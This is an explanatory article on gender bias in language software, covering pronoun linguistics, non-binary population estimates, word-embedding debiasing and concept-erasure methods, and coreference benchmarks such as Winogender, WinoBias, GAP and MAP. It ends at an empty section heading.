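# Gender bias in language technology, from he and she to non-binary pronouns

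## Gender, pronouns and bias in language systems

Gender bias in language technology is the tendency of software that reads, writes or translates text to treat people unfairly because of their gender. Such software includes search engines, translation services, grammar checkers, programs that screen job applications, and chatbots. Research on the subject grew quickly after 2016 and at first dealt almost entirely with women and men. Researchers examined, for example, whether a program treats an engineer as a man by default, or is less accurate at linking *she* than *he* to a surgeon. Since about 2020, researchers have increasingly studied how the same software treats people who are not exclusively women or men, and how it handles the pronouns many of them use, such as singular *they* or the newer *xe*.

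Much of the earlier research assumed what Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, call the "folk" model of gender. In this model, there are two genders, everyone receives one at birth and keeps it for life, and the gendered words of a language match it perfectly. Each of these assumptions is wrong for some people, and understanding where they fail requires a few distinctions from sociology and linguistics.

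### Sex, gender and how many people are non-binary

Statistics Canada bases sex at birth on the reproductive system and other physical characteristics. Some people are intersex, meaning that their chromosomes, hormones or anatomy do not fit the usual definitions of male or female. The agency distinguishes sex from gender, which is a person's identity as a man, a woman or a non-binary person. Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender. Gender expression is visible, through clothes, hair and body language for example, and need not match identity, so a non-binary person may look like a man to a stranger.

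Cisgender people have the gender that others assigned them at birth, and transgender people have a different one. Non-binary people are not exclusively men or women. They include people whose gender shifts with time or context, who often call themselves genderfluid, and people who experience no gender, who often call themselves agender. Some but not all non-binary people also describe themselves as transgender. A form or research paper has a cisgender framing if it is written as though everybody is cisgender.

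Cao and Daumé also describe a principle of self-determination, which makes each person the final authority on their own gender. Under this principle, a program cannot detect gender from a name, a photograph or a writing style, so it must either guess or use what the person has said.

About 1% of adults in the United States are non-binary. Pew Research Center's *About 5% of young adults in the U.S. say their gender is …* (2022) reports a survey of 10,188 adults from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Of those surveyed, 1.6% were transgender or non-binary, and 3.0% of those under 30 were non-binary. *Nonbinary and Transgender Identities and Earnings* (Carpenter, Feir and colleagues, 2026) gives the non-binary share of all adults in that survey as 1%. Gallup's *LGBTQ+ Identification in U.S. Rises to 9.3%* (2025) reports a similar figure, between 1% and 2%, from telephone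 interviews with more than 14,000 adults in 2024.

Censuses find far fewer non-binary people. Statistics Canada (2022) counted 41,355 in the 2021 census, or 0.14% of those aged 15 and older, and the census of England and Wales in the same year found 0.06%. Carpenter and colleagues, who linked the Canadian census to tax records, warn that people may underreport their gender in such data. The design of the forms probably also matters. Pew had people answer for themselves and listed "nonbinary" as an option. The Canadian form asked for "this person's gender", offered male, female and a blank line, and let one member of a household answer for the others, so a young adult who had not told their parents they were non-binary could easily be recorded as a man or a woman. Definitions also affect the count. The Williams Institute's *New estimate*, from a research center at the University of California,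 Los Angeles, gives a figure of about 707,000 non-binary adults in the United States, but it includes only those who identify as transgender.

### Gender in grammar, in words and in reference

"Gender" has a second set of meanings in linguistics, and much confusion in research on language software comes from mixing up the two sets. Cao and Daumé distinguish three kinds of linguistic gender.

*Grammatical gender* sorts nouns into classes and makes other words agree with them. In Italian, a new table is *un tavolo nuovo* and a new lamp is *una lampada nuova*. The article and adjective change with the noun, though neither object is male or female. In English they stay the same, as in *a new table* and *a new lamp*, and linguists generally hold that English has no grammatical gender. For nouns that name people, the classes of Italian and German mostly match men and women, with exceptions such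 as German *das Mädchen* ("the girl"), which is neuter.

*Lexical gender* is part of what a word means. *Mother* and German *Mutter* both mean a female parent, whether or not the speaker has an actual mother in mind. In Cao and Daumé's example, "Every son loves his parents", *son* refers to no particular person, but the pronoun is still *his* because *son* is masculine in meaning. English words seldom show lexical gender in their form, but *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) gives *policeman* and *waitress* as examples that do.

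*Referential gender* appears only when someone speaks about a particular person. *Alex left her coat* presents Alex as female, while *Alex left their coat* does not present Alex as either female or male. English marks referential gender mostly through pronouns. Italian marks it in more parts of the sentence. "Alex has arrived" does not indicate Alex's gender in English, but in Italian it is either *Alex è arrivata*, with a feminine ending, or *Alex è arrivato*, with a masculine one, because the standard language has no third ending.

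Readers often assign a gender to a person when the text gives none, which is called *gendering*. Many people who read "My cousin is a librarian" infer that the cousin is a woman, although neither noun has lexical gender and English has no grammatical gender. They rely on social expectations about librarians. Software trained on human writing can make the same kind of inference as readily as a human reader.

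### The forms of they, xe and ze

An English third-person pronoun has five forms. Neopronouns, which are newer sets outside the established ones, fill the same five places.

| Use in a sentence | they | xe | ze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject: "___ laughed" | they | xe | ze |
| Object: "I called ___" | them | xem | zir |
| Possessive before a noun: "___ coat" | their | xyr | zir |
| Possessive alone: "the coat is ___" | theirs | xyrs | zirs |
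| Reflexive: "Alex hurt ___" | themself | xemself | zirself |

*They* takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person (*they are a writer*), whereas *xe* and *ze* take a singular verb (*xe is a writer*). *Ze* often goes with *hir* instead of *zir*, and some people write *xim* and *xis* instead of *xem* and *xyr*.

At least one neopronoun dates from the nineteenth century. *Nonbinary pronouns in X (Twitter) bios*, by Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández, reproduces a list from Wikipedia that dates *thon* to 1884, *xe* to 1973 and *ze/hir* to 1998. The dates are rough. The list dates *fae* to 2020, but 4.1% of respondents had already chosen it in 2016 in the Gender Census (2025), a yearly volunteer-run survey of people who are not exclusively women or men. The survey's report also traces *thon* to 1858. Neopronouns remain very rare in ordinary writing. Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández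 cite a search of four large text collections for *xe*, *ze* and *zie* that found just over a hundred occurrences.

### Why some speakers accept one singular they and reject another

English speakers have used *they* for an unspecified person since the Middle Ages, as in *someone left their coat*. From about 1770, usage guides condemned this use, arguing that a plural pronoun cannot stand for a singular noun. Of 77 guides in a historical database, 58 discuss it. From the 1960s, feminists objected to the usual alternative, *he*, arguing that a masculine pronoun could not stand for everybody, and singular *they* regained much of its acceptance.

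The more recent use of singular *they* is for a known person, as in *Alex left their coat*. Merriam-Webster listed *they* as a non-binary pronoun in 2019. Many people who say *someone left their coat* without noticing the pronoun object to the sentence about Alex. The old complaint that *they* is plural cannot explain the difference, since *someone* and *Alex* are both singular.

*Abolishing Gender on D* (Conrod, 2022) compares four sentences that use singular *they*. Hardly anyone objects to *Every student should do their homework*, and *The ideal student never forgets their homework* is also acceptable. Speakers disagree about *That syntax professor loves their job*, and they disagree more about *Jayden loves their job*, which uses a proper name. If number were the problem, all four should sound bad, so Conrod concludes that the problem is gender.

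On this analysis, every pronoun contains a position called D, for determiner, the same position that *the* occupies in *the student*. For conservative speakers, when a pronoun refers to one specific individual, its D has an empty slot for gender, and the sentence is ungrammatical unless something fills it. *He* and *she* can fill the slot, but *they* can't because it carries no gender. After *every student*, the pronoun refers to nobody in particular, and its D is of a different kind that has no gender slot. Speakers who accept *Jayden loves their job* have a grammar in which the slot has disappeared, so gender on a pronoun is always optional for them. The analysis also accounts for "a woman can feed a baby with their body", which looks odd in writing but is something people do produce. *Woman* has lexical gender, but the sentence is about no specific woman, so the pronoun has no gender slot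 to fill.

In an earlier survey by Conrod, ratings of singular *they* varied with the speaker's age only when it referred back to a proper name. One would expect this if the language were changing from one generation to the next. It is weaker evidence for the slot, because linguists who instead explain the resistance through gender features on names and nouns would expect the same age pattern. On each account, a person can find *Jayden loves their job* ungrammatical without holding any opinion about Jayden.

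### Why a pronoun does not reveal a gender

Pronouns do not correspond one-to-one with genders, though many computer tests treat *they* as the non-binary pronoun and *he* and *she* as the pronouns of men and women. Some men who perform in drag go by *she* on stage and *he* off it. Some non-binary people use *he* or *she* all the time, and others change with the setting. *Variation in English gendered pronouns* likens English pronouns more to honorifics, the titles and forms of address that a speaker picks to suit a person and an occasion, than to a system of noun classes.

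The Gender Census gives the fullest figures on which pronouns non-binary people want others to use. In August 2025, 43,096 people answered it, after confirming that they did not fit entirely and always into "woman" or "man". Of these, 75.0% were happy for others to use *they*, 40.6% *he*, 34.1% *she* and 22.8% *it*. The most common neopronoun was *xe*, at 8.8%, while *ze/zir* had 5.7%, and 32.9% of respondents picked or wrote in at least one neopronoun. The percentages total more than 100 because respondents accepted 2.2 sets each on average. A further complication for software is that 14.4% were happy for others to avoid pronouns or repeat their name instead.

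These figures do not generalize to all non-binary people. The respondents were self-selected and came through social media and word of mouth. Three quarters were 30 or younger, and more than half lived in the United States. They also had to answer as if everyone accepted all pronouns and found them easy to learn, so their answers reflect their wishes more than their daily practice.

People seem more cautious in what they declare in public. Loureiro-Porto and Ariza-Fernández examined 1,980 profiles on X, formerly Twitter, that listed a non-binary pronoun. Combinations such as *they/she* were more common than a single set, and neopronouns were rare. Because they searched for pronouns other than *he* and *she*, they could not find non-binary people who list only one of those two. Even so, both sources contradict the assumption that each person uses only one set of pronouns. When a program processes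 a text with *she* in one paragraph and *they* in the next, both words may refer to a single person whose pronouns are *she/they*.

### How software handles people, and how it harms them

A *token* is a word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit. A *language model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict tokens, so it can complete a sentence or write a new one. A *word embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns these numbers from the words that appear near the word, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. *Coreference resolution* is the task of identifying which expressions in a text refer to the same person or thing. In *Alex called Maria because xe was late*, a coreference system has to determine whether *xe* refers to Alex or Maria.

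Gender errors in language systems can cause two kinds of harm. *Allocational harm* concerns what people are denied, such as a job, a loan or a service. *Representational harm* concerns how a system depicts people, including whether it depicts them at all. Cao and Daumé give a hypothetical example of each. In the first, a company uses software to extract work experience from résumés, and one applicant has transitioned and changed his pronouns. If the software cannot connect the *she* of an old document with the *he* of a new one, it may omit some of his jobs, and he may not be hired. In the second, an author writes a third-person autobiography with the pronoun *hir*, and a grammar checker marks every instance as an error, even though the pronoun is correct. Only tests can show how often real systems behave like this.

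One failure can do both kinds of harm. If a search engine ranks pages by how often they mention a person, but does not recognize *xe* and *xyr* as mentions, pages about someone who uses those pronouns will rank lower. That person becomes harder to find, and anyone searching for them gets worse service.

*Misgendering* means referring to someone with gendered words that do not match their gender or their declared pronouns, which are the pronouns a text or user has stated for them. It can also happen to cisgender people. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* links respect for the pronouns of transgender and non-binary young people to greater well-being. A system *genders* someone when it assigns a gender that its input did not supply, whether or not that gender is correct. For example, a translation program that renders "Alex has arrived" as *Alex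 è arrivata* has gendered Alex, because the Italian is feminine and nothing in the English is. If Alex is not a woman, the program has also misgendered Alex.

*Erasure* means treating non-binary genders as if they did not exist. A common example is a form that offers only "male" and "female". Erasure can happen without an incorrect statement about anyone, which makes it easy to overlook in research. For example, a program that fails on every *xe* can still get a perfect score on a test that contains only *he* and *she*.

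## Removing the he–she direction from word embeddings

Much of the early research on gender bias in language software dealt with word embeddings, because many other programs take them as input. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a popular embedding that the program word2vec had learned from Google News articles. The embedding gives each word 300 numbers, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point or as an arrow (a *vector*) from the origin to that point. The researchers rescaled every vector to length 1 and worked mostly with 26,377 common lower-case words and phrases.

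For two vectors of length 1, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which equals the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Differences between vectors also carry meaning. The difference *man* − *woman* is close to *king* − *queen*, so a program can solve the puzzle "man is to king as woman is to x" by arithmetic. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x" with *homemaker*. Bolukbasi and colleagues describe how such associations could do harm in a search engine. If two students' web pages differ only in the names John and Mary, and the embedding places *John* closer than *Mary* to computing terms, a search for computer science students could rank John's page higher.

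To find out how common such stereotypes were, the researchers used a program to list the word pairs whose difference was most nearly parallel to *she* − *he*. Ten crowd workers in the United States then judged each of the top 150 pairs. For 19% of the pairs, including *nurse*–*surgeon* and *sewing*–*carpentry*, a majority of the workers found a gender stereotype. They judged many others, such as *queen*–*king*, to be appropriate.

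### Computing a gender direction

A single pair such as *she*–*he* gives only a rough indication of gender, since words have other uses. *Man* can be an exclamation or a verb, and one can *grandfather* a regulation but not *grandmother* it. The authors therefore took ten pairs:

- she–he, her–his, herself–himself
- woman–man, girl–boy, gal–guy, female–male
- mother–father, daughter–son
- Mary–John

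They computed the ten difference vectors and then their top *principal component*, the single direction along which the differences vary most. It explained most of the variation, far more than expected from random vectors. They named this direction g and scaled it to length 1.

A word's gender score is its cosine with g, which is also the length of its *projection* on the g axis. A score of zero means that the word leans toward neither *he* nor *she*. The average absolute score for 327 occupation words was 0.08.

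### Neutralize and equalize

The method, called *hard debiasing*, next needs a list of words that should be neutral. Since most words are, Bolukbasi and colleagues listed the exceptions. They searched dictionary definitions for words such as *female*, *man* and *daughter*, went through the results by hand, and kept 218 gender-specific words. When in doubt, they classed a word as neutral. A classifier trained on this list then identified more gender-specific words in the full embedding of three million terms.

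The *neutralize* step changes every remaining word w. It subtracts the word's projection on g and stretches the result back to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖

In this formula, w·g is the gender score and the double bars mean length. For a two-dimensional example, let g be the horizontal axis, with *she* on the left and *he* on the right, and let the vertical axis stand for everything else about a word. Suppose *nurse* is at (−0.6, 0.8). Its projection on g is (−0.6, 0), and subtracting that leaves (0, 0.8). Dividing by the length, 0.8, gives (0, 1).

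*Nurse* now has no gender score, but it may still be closer to one pronoun than to the other. Suppose *she* is at (−0.8, 0.6) and *he* at (0.6, 0.8). The cosine of the new *nurse* is 0.6 with *she* and 0.8 with *he*, because the two pronouns differ on the vertical axis as well. The *equalize* step removes this difference. For a pair of gendered words with average μ, it computes ν = μ − (μ·g)g, the part of the average that has nothing to do with g, and moves the two words to

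ν + √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g and ν − √(1 − ‖ν‖²) g

In the example, μ is (−0.1, 0.7) and ν is (0, 0.7), so *he* moves to (0.71, 0.7) and *she* to (−0.71, 0.7). *Nurse* now has a cosine of 0.7 with both.

After hard debiasing, the share of the top 150 analogies that most workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to x" with *nurse*, and the debiased one completed it with *physician*. The number of appropriate analogies and the scores on standard tests of word similarity stayed about the same. A gentler version of the method, which only reduces the projection on g, removed fewer stereotypes.

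### Where the method puts they

The 218 gender-specific words include *he*, *she*, *his* and *hers*, but not *they*, so *they* is neutralized. In the two-dimensional example, it ends up at (0, 1), the same point as *nurse*. In the real embedding, the other 299 dimensions would keep the two words apart, but both would have the same gender score as *table*.

This does no harm for most uses of *they*. In the embedding, a single vector covers both the plural, which has no gender, and the singular, as in *someone left their coat* and *Alex left their coat*. Reading the axis as a description of gender in general is a problem, because a score of zero then has to stand for both a word with no gender and a person whose gender is neither female nor male. Any other score makes a word somewhat feminine or somewhat masculine, so no score specifically means "non-binary".

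With a single direction g, the equalize formula can put a word at only two points, one on each side of ν. If one adds *they* to the pair *she*–*he*, the formula moves it to exactly the same point as *he* or *she*, depending on which side of the average it started. If *they* started exactly at the average, the general form of the formula divides zero by zero.

The debiased analogies contain a small example of the same difficulty. The pairs parallel to *she*–*he* include *hers*–*theirs*, with *theirs* in the masculine position. None of the ten workers found this pair appropriate.

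Bolukbasi and colleagues state that they focus on female–male bias, though their general formulas allow larger word sets and more than one direction. They credit a 2015 blog post by Schmidt, *Rejecting the gender binary*, which despite its title also started from gendered pairs. It proposed removing several gender dimensions from an embedding, one for each pair.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

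Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) developed a statistical test for detecting bias in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, while Bolukbasi's group worked on removing it. They adapted the Implicit Association Test from psychology, in which people sort words by pressing keys and respond faster when two categories seem to belong together. Their version for embeddings uses cosines between word vectors instead of reaction times.

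The Word Embedding Association Test needs four lists of words. Two contain *targets*, such as male names (X) and female names (Y), and two contain *attributes*, such as career words (A) and family words (B). For each target word w, one computes

s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

If *John* has an average cosine of 0.30 with the career words and 0.20 with the family words, then s(*John*) is 0.10. The effect size compares the two groups of names:

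d = (average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

A permutation test then estimates how often randomly dividing the names into two equal groups would produce a difference at least as large.

Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, another popular embedding, trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. For male and female names with career and family words, d was 1.81. For male and female terms, it was 1.06 with mathematics and arts words and 1.24 with science and arts words. These values are very high, since d cannot exceed 2. It has this limit because it divides the gap between two groups of equal size by a standard deviation that also increases as the gap widens. The values are not comparable with effect sizes in psychology, because the "subjects" are words, and each list in the gender tests had only eight. *A Multilingual Perspective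 on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias.

In a related measurement across 50 occupations, the association of an occupation's name with female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women among its US workers. This suggests that the embedding reflected real gender differences in employment.

The formula for d compares exactly two groups of targets on two groups of attributes. A researcher who wants to include words for non-binary people has to use them in place of the words for men or for women, and rerun the test for each combination.

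### Gender remains after debiasing

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued that hard debiasing mostly hid the bias, even though the drop in stereotyped analogies had suggested that it worked. They tested the debiased Google News embedding and one that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2018 to concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which users could then drop.

In one experiment, researchers took the 500 most feminine and 500 most masculine words by their original gender score, leaving out inherently gendered words such as *mother*. A standard algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using any gender labels. In another experiment, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the original bias of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right about half the time in both experiments.

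| Test | Embedding | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering 1,000 words | Google News | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering 1,000 words | Zhao and colleagues | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the bias of 4,000 words | Google News | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Predicting the bias of 4,000 words | Zhao and colleagues | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Removing one direction hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. Suppose *nurse* and *receptionist* have a cosine of 0.60 and each has a gender score of −0.2. Their scores contribute only 0.04 to the cosine, so after subtraction and rescaling the cosine is still about 0.58. *Nurse* is no longer closer to *she* than to *he*, but it remains close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*, and these words form a recognizable group.

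Bolukbasi and colleagues knew of this problem, which they called indirect bias. They noticed that *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, and estimated that gender accounted for 67% of its similarity to *softball*. But they did not measure how much indirect bias was left across the vocabulary.

Gonen and Goldberg argue that these leftover groupings matter more than analogies about *he* and *she*. A program that screens résumés could learn from past hiring decisions to favor one cluster of words over another, and so favor men, without using a gendered word. Their results are strong evidence that the gender direction is only one symptom of the bias. The results reveal little about non-binary people, because Gonen and Goldberg also sort words into masculine and feminine halves by the same *he*–*she* score.

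### Methods that allow more than two classes

Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, extended hard debiasing to categories with more than two members. They state that gender, race and religion are not binary. They replace the word pairs used by Bolukbasi's group with sets of any size, each containing a word for every class. They subtract each set's average vector from the vectors of its members, then compute the principal components of all these differences together. They keep several components instead of one, so the bias occupies a plane or a higher-dimensional space.

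A plane removes the geometric obstacle because *he*, *she* and *they* can lie at the corners of a triangle, and the equalize step can give them three separate positions. But Manzini and colleagues did not try this. They used sets with more than two members for race and religion, and took their gender vocabulary from the earlier studies by Bolukbasi's and Caliskan's groups.

Manzini and colleagues tested the method on an embedding they had trained on about 56 million sentences by American Reddit users. They measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between words for groups and stereotyped attributes, where 1 means no association. Hard debiasing raised it from 0.623 to 0.700 for gender and from 0.859 to 0.934 for religion. A weakness of this measure is that it also rises if all groups move away from the attributes by the same amount, which leaves the differences between groups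 intact. They also repeated one of Gonen and Goldberg's tests and found that words with similar biases still clustered together.

Extending the gender sets would be harder than adding *they* to one of them. The method works best with many parallel sets. English has plenty of pairs, such as *mother*–*father* and *sister*–*brother*, but the obvious third members, *parent* and *sibling*, apply to people of any gender. The new direction would therefore mostly separate gendered words from neutral ones, and non-binary people would again share a position with words that express no gender. Embeddings also lack meaningful representations of more specific words such as *xe*, *ze* and *nonbinary*, according to a study quoted in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026).

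### Concept erasure

Later methods, known as *concept erasure*, use labeled examples instead of chosen word pairs to learn what to remove. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a *linear* classifier, which separates classes with a straight boundary, to predict gender from the vectors. They remove the directions it relies on, train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat.

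After 35 rounds on GloVe vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling masculine from feminine words had dropped from 100% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing. A small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, still reached 85.0%. The experiments also showed that removing one direction had not been enough because gender information was spread over dozens to hundreds of directions.

The method accepts any number of classes, and this experiment used three: masculine, feminine and neutral. But Ravfogel and colleagues chose the words by their position on the *he*–*she* line, and the neutral class consisted of 7,500 words from the middle of that line, with scores close to zero. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses the same kind of word labels and calls this treatment of gender "ternary".

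*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with an exact formula. It relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. The formula makes these averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible, though this protects only against linear classifiers. The averages of two classes differ along at most one direction, and those of three can differ along two. The mathematics would allow the labels "man", "woman" and "non-binary".

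In practice, researchers nearly always use two gender labels. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) uses gender as its test case in order to have a "binary unwanted property", and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also assumes two groups, in which case LEACE removes at most one direction. A common test is Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, each labeled with one of 28 occupations and one of two genders. The task is to remove gender while keeping enough information to predict the occupation. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a method that does this better than competing methods, even against nonlinear classifiers. Non-binary people are either labeled as men or women in this data or missing from it. A better formula cannot correct this, because the assumption of two genders is now in the labels rather than the formulas.

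Erasure is meant to make gender unrecoverable. That suits a program that ranks job applicants, but a program that has to refer to Alex correctly needs to keep the information that Alex uses *they*.

### Neutral language as a target of its own

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) treats neutral wording as something for a model to produce, just like feminine and masculine wording. The study used two fairly small language models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 billion). Such models process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains thousands of *neurons*, units that produce a number for every token.

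The researchers assembled two collections of sentences in feminine, masculine and neutral versions. InclusiveGender has 8,600 sentences of each kind, which GPT-4o wrote from lists of gendered terms and their neutral equivalents. GCGender has 4,176 sentences in all and combines an existing set of gendered sentences with neutral rewrites by another language model.

They compared each neuron's activity on one kind of sentence with its activity on the other two. The score combines the difference in average activity measured in standard deviations, the difference relative to the average for the other sentences, and how much more often the neuron is active. They assigned a neuron to a category only if that category had the highest score and the score passed a set of thresholds. On InclusiveGender, most of the selected neurons were in the first one to three layers.

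To test whether these neurons control gendered wording, You and colleagues asked the models to rewrite sentences in a target form, with and without intervention. For a neutral target, the intervention switched off the feminine and masculine neurons and left the neutral ones on. They then counted masculine, feminine and neutral terms as a share of all words. A successful intervention should keep or raise the share of target terms and lower the shares of the other two.

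It met this standard in all eight tests with a feminine or masculine target. Neutral targets gave much weaker results, as these changes in percentage points show:

| Model and sentences | Masculine terms | Feminine terms | Neutral terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, InclusiveGender | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5, GCGender | −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, InclusiveGender | −0.02 | 0.00 | −0.31 |
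| Llama 3.1, GCGender | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only Qwen on InclusiveGender produced more neutral terms, by about one extra word in 450. The changes are so small partly because the models already had instructions to use the target form. Two earlier methods for selecting neurons caused much larger shifts, often in the wrong direction. One lowered the share of neutral terms by 10.42 points when Llama was supposed to write neutrally. The other raised it by 5.81 points in Qwen with almost no change in gendered terms. That may be better than the newer method's result, but word counts cannot distinguish good neutral prose from repetitive text.

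Human ratings were more favorable. Two annotators rated 200 rewrites with the intervention and 200 without. They found the intended gender form in 99.0% and 94.4% of the rewrites with the intervention, compared with 85.4% and 86.9% without it. They disagreed about whether the intervention damaged the meaning. With it, one annotator's rating for preserving the main idea rose from 98.0% to 100%, while the other's fell from 93.4% to 85.9%. These ratings pool all three target forms, so they do not show how well neutral rewriting worked by itself.

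You et al. acknowledge that their method may select neurons that are not exclusive to one category, especially for neutral language. That is plausible because the neutral category is broad. Its terms include *they*, *person* and *individual*, so a model can raise its neutral score by using Alex's declared pronoun, *they*, or by writing "the individual" and never using the pronoun.

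## Coreference tests, from he and she to they and xe

Unlike word embeddings, which only record which words occur in similar contexts, a coreference system identifies which person a pronoun refers to. Researchers can check each answer against the correct one. Many tests of gender bias in these systems use *Winograd schemas*, pairs of sentences that begin the same way and contain the same pronoun, which refers to a different person in each sentence.

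One such pair begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though" and ends either "she knew it was too late", where *she* is the paramedic, or "she was already dead", where *she* is the passenger. Readers work this out from what they know about CPR, so the answers stay the same if *he* or *they* replaces *she*. If a program links *he* but not *she* to the paramedic in the same sentence, only the pronoun can have caused the difference.

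### Three datasets from 2018

Three research groups published datasets for such tests in 2018. Two of them wrote Winograd-style sentences about workers, and the third collected real text.

| Dataset | Material | Size | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | Invented sentences about a worker and another person | 720 sentences | he, she, they |
| WinoBias | Invented sentences about two workers | 3,160 sentences | he, she |
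| GAP | Wikipedia passages with two names | 8,908 pronoun–name pairs | he, she |

The paramedic example comes from Winogender, a test set introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). Its 720 sentences combine 60 occupations with two endings, two descriptions of the other person ("the passenger" or "someone") and three pronouns. Ten crowd workers judged every sentence, and the majority chose the intended answer for all but two, both of which contained *they*.

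The researchers then tested a system of hand-written rules, a statistical system and a neural network. The worker is the correct answer in half of the sentences for every pronoun. These are the shares that each system linked to the worker:

| System | he | she | they |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 72% | 29% | 1% |
| Statistical | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| Neural | 87% | 80% | 36% |

A system can reach the 50% in the last column with wrong links, so that figure does not show that the statistical system handled *they* well. All three systems often linked *they* to neither person, possibly because the pronoun can also be plural. The differences between *he* and *she* followed and exaggerated occupational stereotypes. Women made up 38.5% of managers in the United States, but only 5.18% of the mentions of *manager* were female in a word-statistics list that these systems use. None of the three systems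 treated any manager as female.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in another paper titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built WinoBias around pairs of occupations. In "The carpenter met with the teacher so that she could fix the cabinets", *she* refers to the carpenter. This goes against the stereotype, as 2% of carpenters in their employment statistics were women, compared with 78% of teachers. Zhao and colleagues compared sentences like this with ones in which the correct answer fits the stereotype.

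Across three systems, F1 scores were on average 21.1 points lower when the correct answer went against a gender stereotype. F1 combines *precision*, the share of a system's links that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct links that the system finds. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, so it is high only when both are high.

Zhao and colleagues removed most of this gap. Many coreference systems learn from OntoNotes, a large collection of news and other text in which people have marked the correct links. More than 80% of the people referred to as *he* or *she* in OntoNotes are male. The researchers made a second copy with the genders swapped, replaced names with neutral codes, and trained systems on both copies. They also used embeddings treated with hard debiasing. On the sentences that require knowledge of the situation, a neural system's gap shrank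 from 27.2 points to 2.1, while its F1 on OntoNotes fell only from 67.2 to 66.5. But the swapping rules replace each gendered word with one for the opposite gender, so the second copy adds no examples of singular *they*.

Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018), in *Mind the GAP*, used Wikipedia because invented sentences may lack the difficulties of real text. Each passage in their GAP dataset has two names and a pronoun that may refer to either or neither. Their search found nine passages with a masculine pronoun for every one with a feminine pronoun, so they selected equal numbers. Four existing systems reached an F1 of at most 64.7, and their scores for feminine pronouns were 82% to 92% of their scores for masculine ones. This ratio is the dataset's measure of bias, and it doesn't cover any other pronouns.

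### Removing gender cues one at a time

GAP includes only passages in which both named people have the same gender, so that gender cannot give away the answer. Cao and Daumé, who point out that GAP's documentation does not explain how its makers determined anyone's gender, dropped this condition. They wanted to find out how much people and programs rely on gender when it is available. Their dataset MAP, for Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun, contains Wikipedia passages in which one pronoun could refer to either of two names. They hid gender in these passages with four kinds of edit:

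- They replaced *he* and *she* with *they*, *xey* or *ze*.
- They replaced each name with a random surname and an initial.
- They replaced nouns such as *sister* with neutral ones such as *sibling*.
- They deleted titles such as *Mrs.*

With all four edits, "Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt was the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson" becomes "M. Booth was the younger sibling of T. Schneider", and a later *she* becomes *they*.

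Cao and Daumé made one kind of edit at a time to the original text, which shows how much a cue matters while the others remain. They also started from the fully edited text, restored the pronouns, and then added back names, nouns or titles. When only the pronouns are back, any improvement must come from social expectations. For example, a reader who sees *she* may choose M. Booth because the passage calls T. Schneider the 36th President of the United States.

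Crowd workers picked one of the two names for each pronoun and rated how sure they were. Hiding the pronouns' gender significantly lowered their accuracy. Names also helped them. Removing gendered nouns or titles had no significant effect, but only 49% of the passages contained a gendered noun and 3% a title, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect of titles. Hiding only the pronouns' gender lowered accuracy as much as hiding all the gender cues. This makes sense, because *Mrs.* or *sister* helps a reader only if the pronoun has a gender to match.

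Five freely available coreference systems mostly followed the same pattern. They were significantly less accurate than people on every version of the text, and their accuracy dropped sharply when gender was removed from the pronouns.

The drop probably overstates how much people and programs rely on gender. Replacing *she* with *ze* removes a gender cue, but it also adds a word that readers seldom see and some programs do not recognize. An author who had used *they* from the start might also have repeated a name wherever the pronoun was unclear. Ordinary text about a person who uses *ze* still combines the missing cue with the unfamiliar word, though, so separating the two matters more for explaining the failure than for judging its effect on that person.

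### Texts by and about trans and non-binary people

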